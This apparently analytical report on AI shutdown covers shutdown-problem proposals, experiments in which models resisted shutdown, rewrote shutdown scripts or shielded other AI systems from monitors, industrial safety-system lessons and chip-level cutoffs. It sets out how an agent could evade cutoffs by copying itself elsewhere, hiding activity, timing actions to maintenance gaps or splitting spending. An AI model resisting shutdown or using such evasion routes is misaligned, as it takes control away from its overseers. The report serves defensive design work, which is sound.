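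*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a possible loophole. An agent with no preference between outcomes where the shutdown button is pressed and outcomes where it isn't could cause a press in some situations and prevent one in others, improving its results while keeping the overall probability of a press the same. People would then lose control over when the button works. Thornley replies in a comment that the agent would already strictly prefer not to resist, and that this tactic would not change that preference.

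Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on small agents that collect coins in grid worlds. As Thorstad describes the results, the agents learned to choose almost randomly among the available run lengths while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad objects that an agent able to extend its run from two steps to five would do so only about half the time, however many more coins it could collect. By the same logic, a self-funding agent would be as likely to let its server lease run out as to renew it. That would weaken the resource loop, but a developer who wanted the agent's income would have little reason to train it this way.

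Some researchers want to combine these ideas. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences. It requires the AI's preferences about outcomes and its preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other.

### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being switched off. Its designers make shutdown hard to reach, so the system does useful work only as a second-best option. A system powerful enough to reach shutdown anyway would turn itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

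The design uses two sandboxes, or restricted environments, one inside the other. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability can get out of it. A simple, reliable off button is just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. One worrying ability is unrestricted internet access, so the designers could set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as it receives a visit. A system that gained internet access could then immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down.

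Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They acknowledge the objection that such a system might manipulate people into switching it off, but do not consider it serious. Conitzer adds other problems. The system might create more AI systems to make sure it stays off, or people might come to depend on it before it finds the shutdown button. People might also turn it back on in a stronger inner sandbox, which would defeat the purpose.

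Conitzer's informal proof that the method prevents dangerous AI needs four assumptions:

1. Any dangerous set of abilities is preceded by a weaker set that is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system with abilities in between before they try anything more powerful.
3. That system immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button.
4. People then stop building stronger systems.

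If each of the four assumptions independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be about a 66% chance that all four were true. The third also depends on training being successful, which is the original problem. Conitzer presents the method as one safeguard to use alongside others.

### How current models respond

Across 63,000 trials based on software work, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply with verifiable stop requests at most 0.3% of the time in any setting, compared with up to 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (The Straits Times) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted shutdown in 39% of runs after a warning. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted in 40% of runs without guardrails and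 12% with them.

The low rates depend partly on the models' ability to check who sent the request. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, non-compliance on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. Obeying every request is also unsafe. When the researchers planted false stop requests in files the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. Neon faced the same problem when its developer wrote from an unfamiliar address. Signed orders help, but some models kept working after confirming a signature, often to finish the job.

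Unclear instructions may explain much of the resistance to shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which 13 models worked through math problems until they received a notice that the next request would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

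Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model complied immediately in only 7% of runs at first, and in 84% when the instructions warned it of a possible shutdown and told it to comply. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority over the math, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied when told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini, and all three models complied when the shutdown came after the task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate of resistance similarly fell from 39% to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

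Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment is better evidence of accidents caused by ambiguous instructions than of models with their own agenda. It does not rule out self-preservation or claim that its wording would always work. A commenter on the post argues that the models may still treat staying on as useful and just give more weight to explicit orders. If so, developers would have to anticipate and forbid every harmful shortcut. Whether the cause is confusion or self-preservation makes little difference to someone trying to stop a system, because it keeps running in both cases.

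Instructions may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports another Google DeepMind finding, that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves when prompts did not stress the importance of their goals. But Song, who worked on experiments in which models tried to stop other AI systems from being shut down, told Fortune that the prompts in those experiments contained no such language. Such behavior is a particular concern for cutoffs that rely on an AI monitor, because the monitor might protect the system it is supposed to report.

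These tests provide little evidence about long-term planning. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive, based on two studies, and notes that neither examined resource acquisition or long-term efforts to prevent shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their test. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently in real use. Faisal reports that 80% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs without guardrails showed signs that the model recognized the test.

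### What training leaves for hardware to do

Training and an independent cutoff affect different parts of a system's decision to resist. Using Thornley's notation, let g be the probability of shutdown if the system does nothing, and f the lower probability if it resists. Let V be how much more staying on is worth to the system than stopping, and c the cost of resisting. A system that maximizes expected value gains by resisting only if:

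(g − f) × V > c

Training can reduce V, or raise c by giving the system an aversion to resisting. A cutoff that the system can't alter reduces g − f. Suppose V is 100, c is 2, and resisting would lower the probability of shutdown from 50% to 10%. The expected benefit of resisting, V(g − f), is 40, which is more than c, so the system does better by resisting. If the system can barely affect the switch and resisting lowers the probability only to 49%, the benefit is 1, which is less than c, so the system does better by not resisting.

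The resource loop can undo both effects. V rises as the agent has more to lose, and an agent that can afford another machine can reduce f by copying itself to one the cutoff can't reach. Requiring a license for one chip has little effect if the agent can rent another that doesn't need one.

Training also can't provide an independent cutoff by itself. Willingness to stop is a learned behavior, so it fails the judgment test. The operator can usually train it away, and an agent that modifies itself might lose it. Faisal notes that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its guardrails. A cutoff has different weaknesses. It might act too late or on the wrong signal. If it needs a person's decision, that person may misjudge the danger or, as Conitzer warns, be tempted to keep a profitable system running.

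These differences make the two safeguards more useful together. If training failed in one dangerous case in 100 and the cutoff in one in 20, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one case in 2,000. But the failures may not be independent, because a system that hid its activities could pass its safety tests and also avoid setting off the cutoff. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards at once. A cutoff that depends on an alarm from a similarly trained AI monitor is especially vulnerable to this.

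A cutoff can also change behavior before anyone uses it. A system that knows it can't escape the cutoff has a reason to avoid triggering it. But it could do this by hiding dangerous activity instead of stopping it, or it could move a copy of itself elsewhere in advance. A visible deadline, such as an expiring chip license, might also make the system hurry. In one of Biyani and colleagues' trials, Kimi K3 received a stop request about its token budget (a limit on the text it could process) and tried to finish its work before the budget ran out.

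The models in these experiments could all ignore or get around the stop, so the results don't show whether an inescapable cutoff would deter them. A secret cutoff would be a poor solution, since it might stop working once the system found out about it. Designers should assume that the system knows about the cutoff and has time to prepare for it.

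## What have other industries learned about shutdown systems?

A chemical plant usually has two sets of automatic controls. The basic process control system runs the plant by adjusting valves, pumps and heaters. The safety instrumented system rarely acts. It monitors a few quantities, such as the pressure in a tank, and closes a valve or cuts the power when one passes a fixed trip point. It has three kinds of parts, which correspond to those of an AI cutoff: sensors, a logic solver (the computer or relay circuit that determines whether to trip), and final elements (the valves and breakers that stop the process).

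Plants need a second system, the safety system, because the control system may have caused the emergency. If a faulty level sensor reads too low, the control system keeps filling the tank until it overflows. A safety system that used the same sensor would get the same wrong reading and would not intervene.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards, IEC 61508 for safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts and IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) requires the control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't undermine the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the safety standard. The two systems may exchange information or share a sensor or valve, but if a failure of the shared part could itself cause an emergency, designers must first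 show that the overall risk is acceptable. If one system performs both safety and ordinary functions, programming access to the ordinary functions must not make it possible to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. This last requirement is similar to the alteration test for AI cutoffs.

IEC (2016) has since issued a second edition. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group, still calls separation a fundamental requirement. Its guidance is for buyers of products that combine the two systems, so plants evidently have reasons to combine them.

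Several other rules in the first edition would suit an AI cutoff. After the safety system stops the process, it must keep the process stopped until someone performs a reset. Designers must normally include a manual stop, such as a push button, that works even if the logic solver has failed. If a part would not move to its safe position when it loses power, they must provide backup power and a way to detect the loss. They must also specify in advance the safe state, the trip points, the response time, the highest acceptable rate of false trips and how staff will clear any bypass.

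These rules separate the two systems' equipment, but the same company still runs both. A safety instrumented system with fixed trip points can therefore pass the alteration and judgment tests but fail the operator test.

### How often safety systems fail

Engineers rate a safety function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. IEC groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels:

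| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Designers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If a level 2 function backs it up and fails once in 200 demands, an accident would happen about once in 2,300 years. If the safeguard is another ordinary control system, designers may assume only that it reduces the accident rate by a factor of less than 10.

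IEC tells designers to avoid level 4 where they reasonably can, because it is hard to achieve and maintain. It says they should consider making the process safer or adding other layers of protection instead. Even level 3 is hard to demonstrate by testing alone. It takes about 3,000 successful tests in a row to be 95% confident that a device fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Half of the simulated attacks always evaded the Anthropic monitors, so the monitors would not reach level 1 against those attacks, although the attacks were not a random sample of what the monitors would face.

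Safeguards can also work together. IEC allows a level 2 system and a level 1 system to do the job of a level 3 system, since 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000. Multiplying in this way is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose there are two cutoffs, each with a probability p of failing, and a fraction β of those failures has a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then approximately:

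βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1/100 and β = 0, this is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the first term alone is 1 in 1,000, and the total is about 1 in 925. A third cutoff of the same kind barely helps, because the shared cause disables that one too:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two cutoffs both fail | Three cutoffs all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
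| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

It is often better to make the second cutoff different from the first than to add a third. The IEC requires designers to consider the diversity and physical separation of their safeguards, and gives the example of material that could plug both the relief valves and the safety system's sensors.

An adversary that can reason about both cutoffs makes them more likely to fail together. It can look for a single action that defeats both, such as stealing a password that gives access to each of them. It can also time its actions for when both are out of service. Suppose each cutoff is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then out at once for about 53 minutes a year. An accident at a random time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling within those minutes. That figure doesn't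 apply to an adversary that can see the state of both cutoffs, because it can wait until both are out.

### Chernobyl and the bypassing of safeguards

The way the Chernobyl reactor was running on 26 April 1986, extra power boiled more of the cooling water, and the extra steam sped up the nuclear reaction. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, withdrew much of the account Soviet experts had given in August 1986, which was roughly that operators had switched off the safety systems that would have saved them. The accident is still often described that way.

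Operators could disable protections by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, but the procedures often allowed this. The chief engineer had authorized the blocking of the emergency cooling system, and the advisers believed that this did not affect the accident. The operators had also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have occurred when the turbines stopped. According to the 1986 account, this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but by 1992 the advisers thought it might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

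The reason was a defect in the shutdown system itself. The system stopped the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Each rod had graphite attached below it, and as a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The rods also took 18 seconds to insert fully. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the operators pressed the emergency button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later, the power had risen from about 200 megawatts before the test to more than 530, and it was still rising. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but the IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably a decisive contributor.

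Staff at another plant had discovered the defect in 1983. The chief design engineer told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The reactor also lacked the separation that the IEC now requires in process plants. Operators used the same rods to adjust the power and to shut the reactor down, and once they had raised almost all of them to adjust the power, the rods could no longer shut it down. The operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core, had a required minimum of 15. But the computer that calculated it was about 50 meters from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes per reading, and a low reading did not trigger an automatic shutdown.

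For AI, the main lesson is that people have to test the whole shutdown process under the conditions in which they would need it. A cutoff can pass all three tests of independence and still make things worse. The advisers nevertheless criticized the staff for treating safeguards lightly. The staff had left the emergency cooling blocked for about 11 hours at half power, which was not part of the planned test. Later changes to reactors of this type included a faster shutdown, a control room display of the reactivity margin, and a system requiring two keys to bypass emergency protection. The two-key system at least partly addressed the operator test, since no one could bypass the protection alone.

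Bypassing is also common in ordinary workplaces. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's social accident insurer, DGUV, is based on a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. Respondents estimated that workers had bypassed the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. In wood and metal companies, the figure was 39.6%. An earlier report summarized by DGUV put the figure for stationary industrial machines at 37% or more. The apparent decline may not be real, because the estimates do not come from inspections and the recent survey recruited people partly through trade fairs and social media.

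Respondents most often said that people bypassed safeguards for troubleshooting (63.3%), setting up machines (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). About 45% said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. A cutoff that often interrupts legitimate AI work by mistake would give its operator a similar reason to disable it.

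Of the respondents, 50.7% said that a superior had known about a bypass, and 21.3% had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard. At companies that tolerated bypassing, 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassing. These figures support the operator test, because in many cases requiring a manager's signature as well would have changed nothing. They are weaker evidence for giving an outside party control of the switch, since guards that interfere less with the work might also reduce bypassing.

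### Knight Capital and limits that nobody connected

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order system malfunctioned for 45 minutes. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost Knight over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

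The cause was old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter had once stopped this code when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the code. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven servers but missed the eighth, where new orders then activated the old code. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders.

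Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Staff had to notice a breach on a screen that did not show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

The connection mattered because Knight's losses grew so quickly. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. At that average pace, it would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. If an automatic stop had taken ten seconds to work, the position would have reached about $25 million. Knight would have lost less than $2 million at the same loss rate of about 7% of the position.

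The staff instead tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A simple stop would have worked before anyone understood the fault, which strongly supports having a cutoff that does not require a diagnosis.

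SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already required controls of this kind. A broker with direct market access must have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors or duplicates. It must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate less than five months earlier. The firm paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

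The rule's limits are numerical and need no learned judgment. A self-funding AI agent also sends orders and spends money through other companies' systems, so a cap on its total spending would be a close equivalent. But the rule leaves the broker in charge of the controls. Knight's faulty software was also not trying to avoid them, whereas an agent could split its spending among several accounts to stay below each limit.

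### An attack on the safety system itself

In 2017, intruders broke into the systems of a refinery outside the United States and placed malicious software on its safety system.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the indictment of an employee at a Russian defense ministry institute. The case involves software allegedly designed to stop a refinery's safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The refinery could then have had an accident with no protection or warning. No court has ruled on the allegations.

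The attack failed because the attackers' software twice caused a fault, and each time the safety system automatically shut down the refinery. A safety system that stops the process when something goes wrong inside it can therefore defeat an attack that nobody has noticed. But it worked here because the attackers made a mistake, and more careful attackers might not have caused a fault.

The case also shows that a safety system can be separate from the control system and still run on programmable equipment that an intruder can reach. A cutoff with software that nobody can change remotely would be harder to attack but also harder to repair. The attackers reportedly researched similar refineries in the United States the following year and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. Anyone who learns to defeat one widely used safety product may be able to defeat it at many sites,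 which would be a common-cause failure.

### Simple controllers that take over from learned ones

The simplex architecture lets engineers use a neural network to steer a robot or drone without having to trust the network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine, a simple safe controller that can take over, and a safety monitor that decides when to switch. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to be simple, verified, and able to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. It doesn't have to do the machine's whole job, so a rover's safe controller could just stop the rover.

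The difficult part is deciding when to switch. A safe controller can recover from only some situations. It may be able to steady a pendulum that leans by a few degrees, for example, but not one that has nearly fallen over. Engineers can sometimes calculate a set of states from which recovery is certain, called the region of attraction. The monitor must switch while the machine is still inside this region. When the calculation is too hard, Nesti and colleagues use fixed limits instead, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from obstacles.

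In experiments on a pendulum and a rover, the backup prevented failures caused by the learned controller. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. The switching decision took an average of 0.028 milliseconds. A cautious estimate of the safe region reduces performance, because the monitor then interrupts the learned controller when there is no real danger.

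A growing population of AI copies has a similar boundary, the size beyond which investigators can no longer keep up (60 copies in the earlier illustration). A cutoff would have to act before the population reaches that size. But the number of copies running and the rate at which they multiply may be unknown, while a pendulum's angle is easy to measure.

Research on Simplex also addresses common-cause failures. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary backups remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the overlap in faults. Two AI monitors trained on similar data may miss the same attack, but a spending limit or a power meter would fail for different reasons.

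Nesti and colleagues run the two controllers on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides the hardware between them. Because the hypervisor runs outside the neural network's side, it can shut that side down without interference from malicious software there. A flaw in the hypervisor could affect both sides, but giving each controller its own computer would take more space and power. Their monitor returns control to the neural network once conditions are safe again. An AI agent could exploit such automatic returns to learn where the limits are, so the IEC rule that a stopped process stays stopped until someone resets it seems a better model.

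### What the standards say about AI

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes methods and risks for using AI inside a safety function, using AI to design one, and using non-AI safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls. The third case is the closest to an independent cutoff. The report includes methods for the first two, so it does not rule out AI in safety functions altogether.

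ISO/IEC is still developing a successor, TS 22440, titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1, which will contain the requirements, became a registered project in May 2024. The comment period on a draft of Part 3, a collection of examples, closed in April 2026.

The draft standard sorts AI systems into six usage levels, according to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026). At level A1, an AI makes automated decisions within a safety system. At level D, it has no part in the safety function and is separated well enough that it can't affect that function. The paper's system is at level D. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, which helps operators understand the situation, but an independent emergency shutdown system with a conventional logic solver carries out the shutdown.

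OpenAI's emergency procedure would not qualify for level D, because an AI's alarm starts the process that leads to a pause. To reach level D, OpenAI would need a second trigger that worked without the AI, such as a fixed limit on network traffic, and would have to treat the AI's alarm as extra information. OpenAI could keep its monitor, which might still catch things that a fixed limit would miss.

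### How well the comparison holds

In one respect, AI is easier to stop than a chemical plant. A chip without power computes nothing, while chemicals in a tank can keep reacting after the power is cut. But switching off a chip does not necessarily stop an agent. Shutting down Neon, for example, could have activated its standby copy and made the situation worse, as inserting the control rods did at Chernobyl.

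Stopping everything at once may be unsafe too. IEC tells designers to look for states that are safe individually but dangerous in combination, as when several parts of a plant release gas to the same flare. Similarly, withdrawing a widely used AI model could be dangerous if it interrupts many services at once, even if each could cope with an interruption on its own.

A plant is also in one place, and its designers decide what to measure and which valve to close before it starts running. For an AI incident, Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that officials may have to answer during the emergency: where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Companies could answer some of these questions in advance for their own data centers, but answering them is much harder for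 an agent that has moved to rented servers under another name.

The greatest difference from industrial plants is that an AI agent, unlike the pressure in a tank, could try to avoid a shutdown, for example by staying just below the trip point or waiting until part of the shutdown system is out for maintenance. The 2017 attack shows that plants can have human opponents too, but those attackers had to break in from outside, whereas an AI agent may already have legitimate access to the systems around it.

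This limits what a safety integrity level could mean for an AI cutoff. Engineers could reasonably estimate how often a breaker fails to open when it receives a signal, because breakers have long records and fail in similar ways. They have no such record of how often a capable agent would prevent the signal from being sent, and the rate could change with each new model. A cutoff with a level 3 breaker might stop an accident like Knight's 999 times in 1,000, but its chance of stopping an agent that tried to evade it would still be unknown.

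## How would a cutoff built into the chip work?

An AI agent that can block a shutdown signal can defeat any cutoff that waits for one. A chip avoids this problem if it runs only while it keeps receiving permission, much as some trains brake when the driver lets go of a pedal. The most detailed chip proposals use this kind of dead-man's switch. Other designs wait for an outside order and then disable the chip or slow it down.

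### Permission that runs out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each AI chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip needs, such as part of an addition or the routing of data, and does it only while it has permission:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and does nothing.
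2. Each block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes on to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses a private key to sign a license for that nonce and sends the license back.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which is a permanent part of its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
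5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts until another license arrives.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing a license, because an old license contains an old number. If a million chips with 1,000 blocks each used two licenses per block per day for five years, they would use about 3.65 trillion nonces. Each nonce is 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches any of these is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie gives 1 in 10²⁵ because of a multiplication error, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.) The public key can check licenses but can't create them, so taking a chip apart wouldn't reveal any secret.

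Petrie chose a dead-man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, especially if it is offline and behind shielding. A smuggled chip in a hidden server room would never receive a stop order, but it wouldn't receive a new license either, so it would shut down when its current license ran out. The same applies to an agent that has moved to rented machines under another name, provided the authorizer stops licensing those machines.

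The allowance is set in operations rather than days, so a license meant to last a week at full load would last ten weeks on a chip running at a tenth of that load. An agent that expected to lose its license could therefore run longer by slowing down.

### Why thousands of blocks help

Usually, someone defending a computer has to stop every attack, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie's design reverses this. Getting past one block achieves little, because the others still withhold operations the chip needs. Suppose an attacker has to defeat every block, and the attempts succeed or fail independently:

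| Chance of defeating any one block | Chance of defeating all 1,000 | Chance of defeating all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |

The security logic also sits right next to the circuits it controls, so a physical attack on a block risks ruining the chip.

Petrie's main goal is to stop anyone, even a secret project with a billion dollars to spend, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. Meeting that goal would help prevent illicit training of a frontier model, which needs many chips, but would offer weaker protection against an escaped agent. The larger model in Palisade's break-in experiment ran on two H100s, and an attacker who could unlock 37% of chips would need only five or six attempts to get two.

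The attempts might not be independent, either. A flaw in the shared design, a weakness in the signature method or a stolen signing key could defeat every block at once (a common-cause failure). Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use different signature methods, and some would use no cryptography and compare a license with a long secret stored in the block. Mixing blocks would not help if a thief obtained all the authorizer's keys.

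Redundancy also makes legitimate owners more likely to get a faulty chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that stopped it from working, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one faulty block. Petrie acknowledges the problem but expects manufacturers to manage it with the methods they already use for other repeated circuits.

The blocks would take up little space. Each block needs about 9,000 logic gates to check signatures. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Fitting thousands of blocks into the chip's layout could still complicate its design.

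Renewing licenses also requires sending data out of the data center. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, although 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would send 160 kilobytes. Operators that keep their machines off the internet may object, because random-looking data could hide stolen information.

The design passes the alteration test if the circuits work as intended. An agent might control the software that carries nonces and licenses, but interfering with it would only block licenses, which would stop the chip. The blocks use no learned judgment, though the authorizer might rely on an AI monitor to decide whether to renew a license. The design also passes the operator test if the operator does not hold the signing key.

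### Licensing chips that already exist

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that needs only new firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's hardware, rather than new circuits, so it could work on chips already in use. Each license would name one chip, carry a serial number and allow a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip would check the regulator's signature, record the serial number and reject any later license with the same or a lower number. It would then count down the cycles and halt at zero.

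Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1,410 megahertz, the speed of Nvidia's older A100 chip, that is about 8.2 days.

The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, prevent a return to older versions, and have some permanent memory that outsiders can't easily change. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three features. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, with deployment possible within a year. A more secure hardware version would take two to four years.

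A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory. If it had 100 and used one for each license, it could accept a new license only every 18 days over a five-year life. The chip could instead generate a new random request each time, as in the later design, which would also prevent owners from saving up licenses in case the regulator stopped issuing them. For numbered licenses, Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that an owner has used the old ones before issuing more.

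Software alone should not be able to replace the firmware, because the chip would reject an unsigned version. But a mistake in a signed version could make every chip that still accepts that version vulnerable. Firmware licensing is also weaker on the operator test than the embedded design, because the operator has physical access to the chip and has to defeat only one mechanism. Petrie thought physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

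Owners would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments require it, or make it a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. A smuggler would probably ignore all of these.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports periodic authorization but says that firmware measures are not meant to be perfectly secure. They are meant to supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work. That is a reasonable aim when an adversary needs thousands of chips, but a few failures can be enough for an AI agent that needs only two.

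### A supervisor inside a sealed box

Petrie's licensing designs control only whether a chip may run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, could also control what it runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, which can check it against a set of rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists possible rules, including licenses and limits on the amount of computation or the size of a dataset.

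*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes two strengths of enclosure. An enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough to verify what a company has done with its chips. A binding promise about future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. Otherwise, the company could remove the guarantee processor as soon as it no longer wanted to keep the promise.

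Manufacturers could build the guarantee processor into new chips, which is the most secure option but also the slowest. They could also add it to existing hardware, for instance by replacing the network interface, the part that connects a chip to other machines. This would be faster, but an attacker might more easily separate the added part from the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, about 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong support from senior leaders.

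FlexHEG can pass the operator test, because its rules change only when enough of the designated parties approve. But the ability to update it is also a risk. The 2017 refinery attack showed that intruders can reach programmable safety equipment, and a guarantee processor is much more complicated than a counter that stops at zero. FlexHEG passes the judgment test if its rules only limit operations, but not if they rely on the learned judgment of a classifier used to recognize dangerous work.

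Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build by 2030. That now looks unlikely, since Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical in April 2026.

### A stop message from outside

A license that expires can take days to stop a chip, while a direct order could be much faster if it arrives. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, describes a small module that disables or throttles a chip when the module receives a valid message from an outside monitor.

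The message is 64 bytes long and travels from the chip's caches to main memory like any other data. The module scans this traffic and uses a secret key stored on the chip to verify that the message came from the monitor. It then checks a counter so that it rejects a copy of any message it has already accepted. The message works as a toggle, so without the counter, someone who had recorded a stop message might be able to replay it to switch the chip back on.

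Software has no command for configuring the security module or turning it off, and the operating system and the AI model can't detect its monitoring. Verifying a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be just under a microsecond at the A100's speed. The module takes up less than a millionth of the chip's area. One millionth of an H100's transistors would be 80,000, as many as in two of Petrie's blocks.

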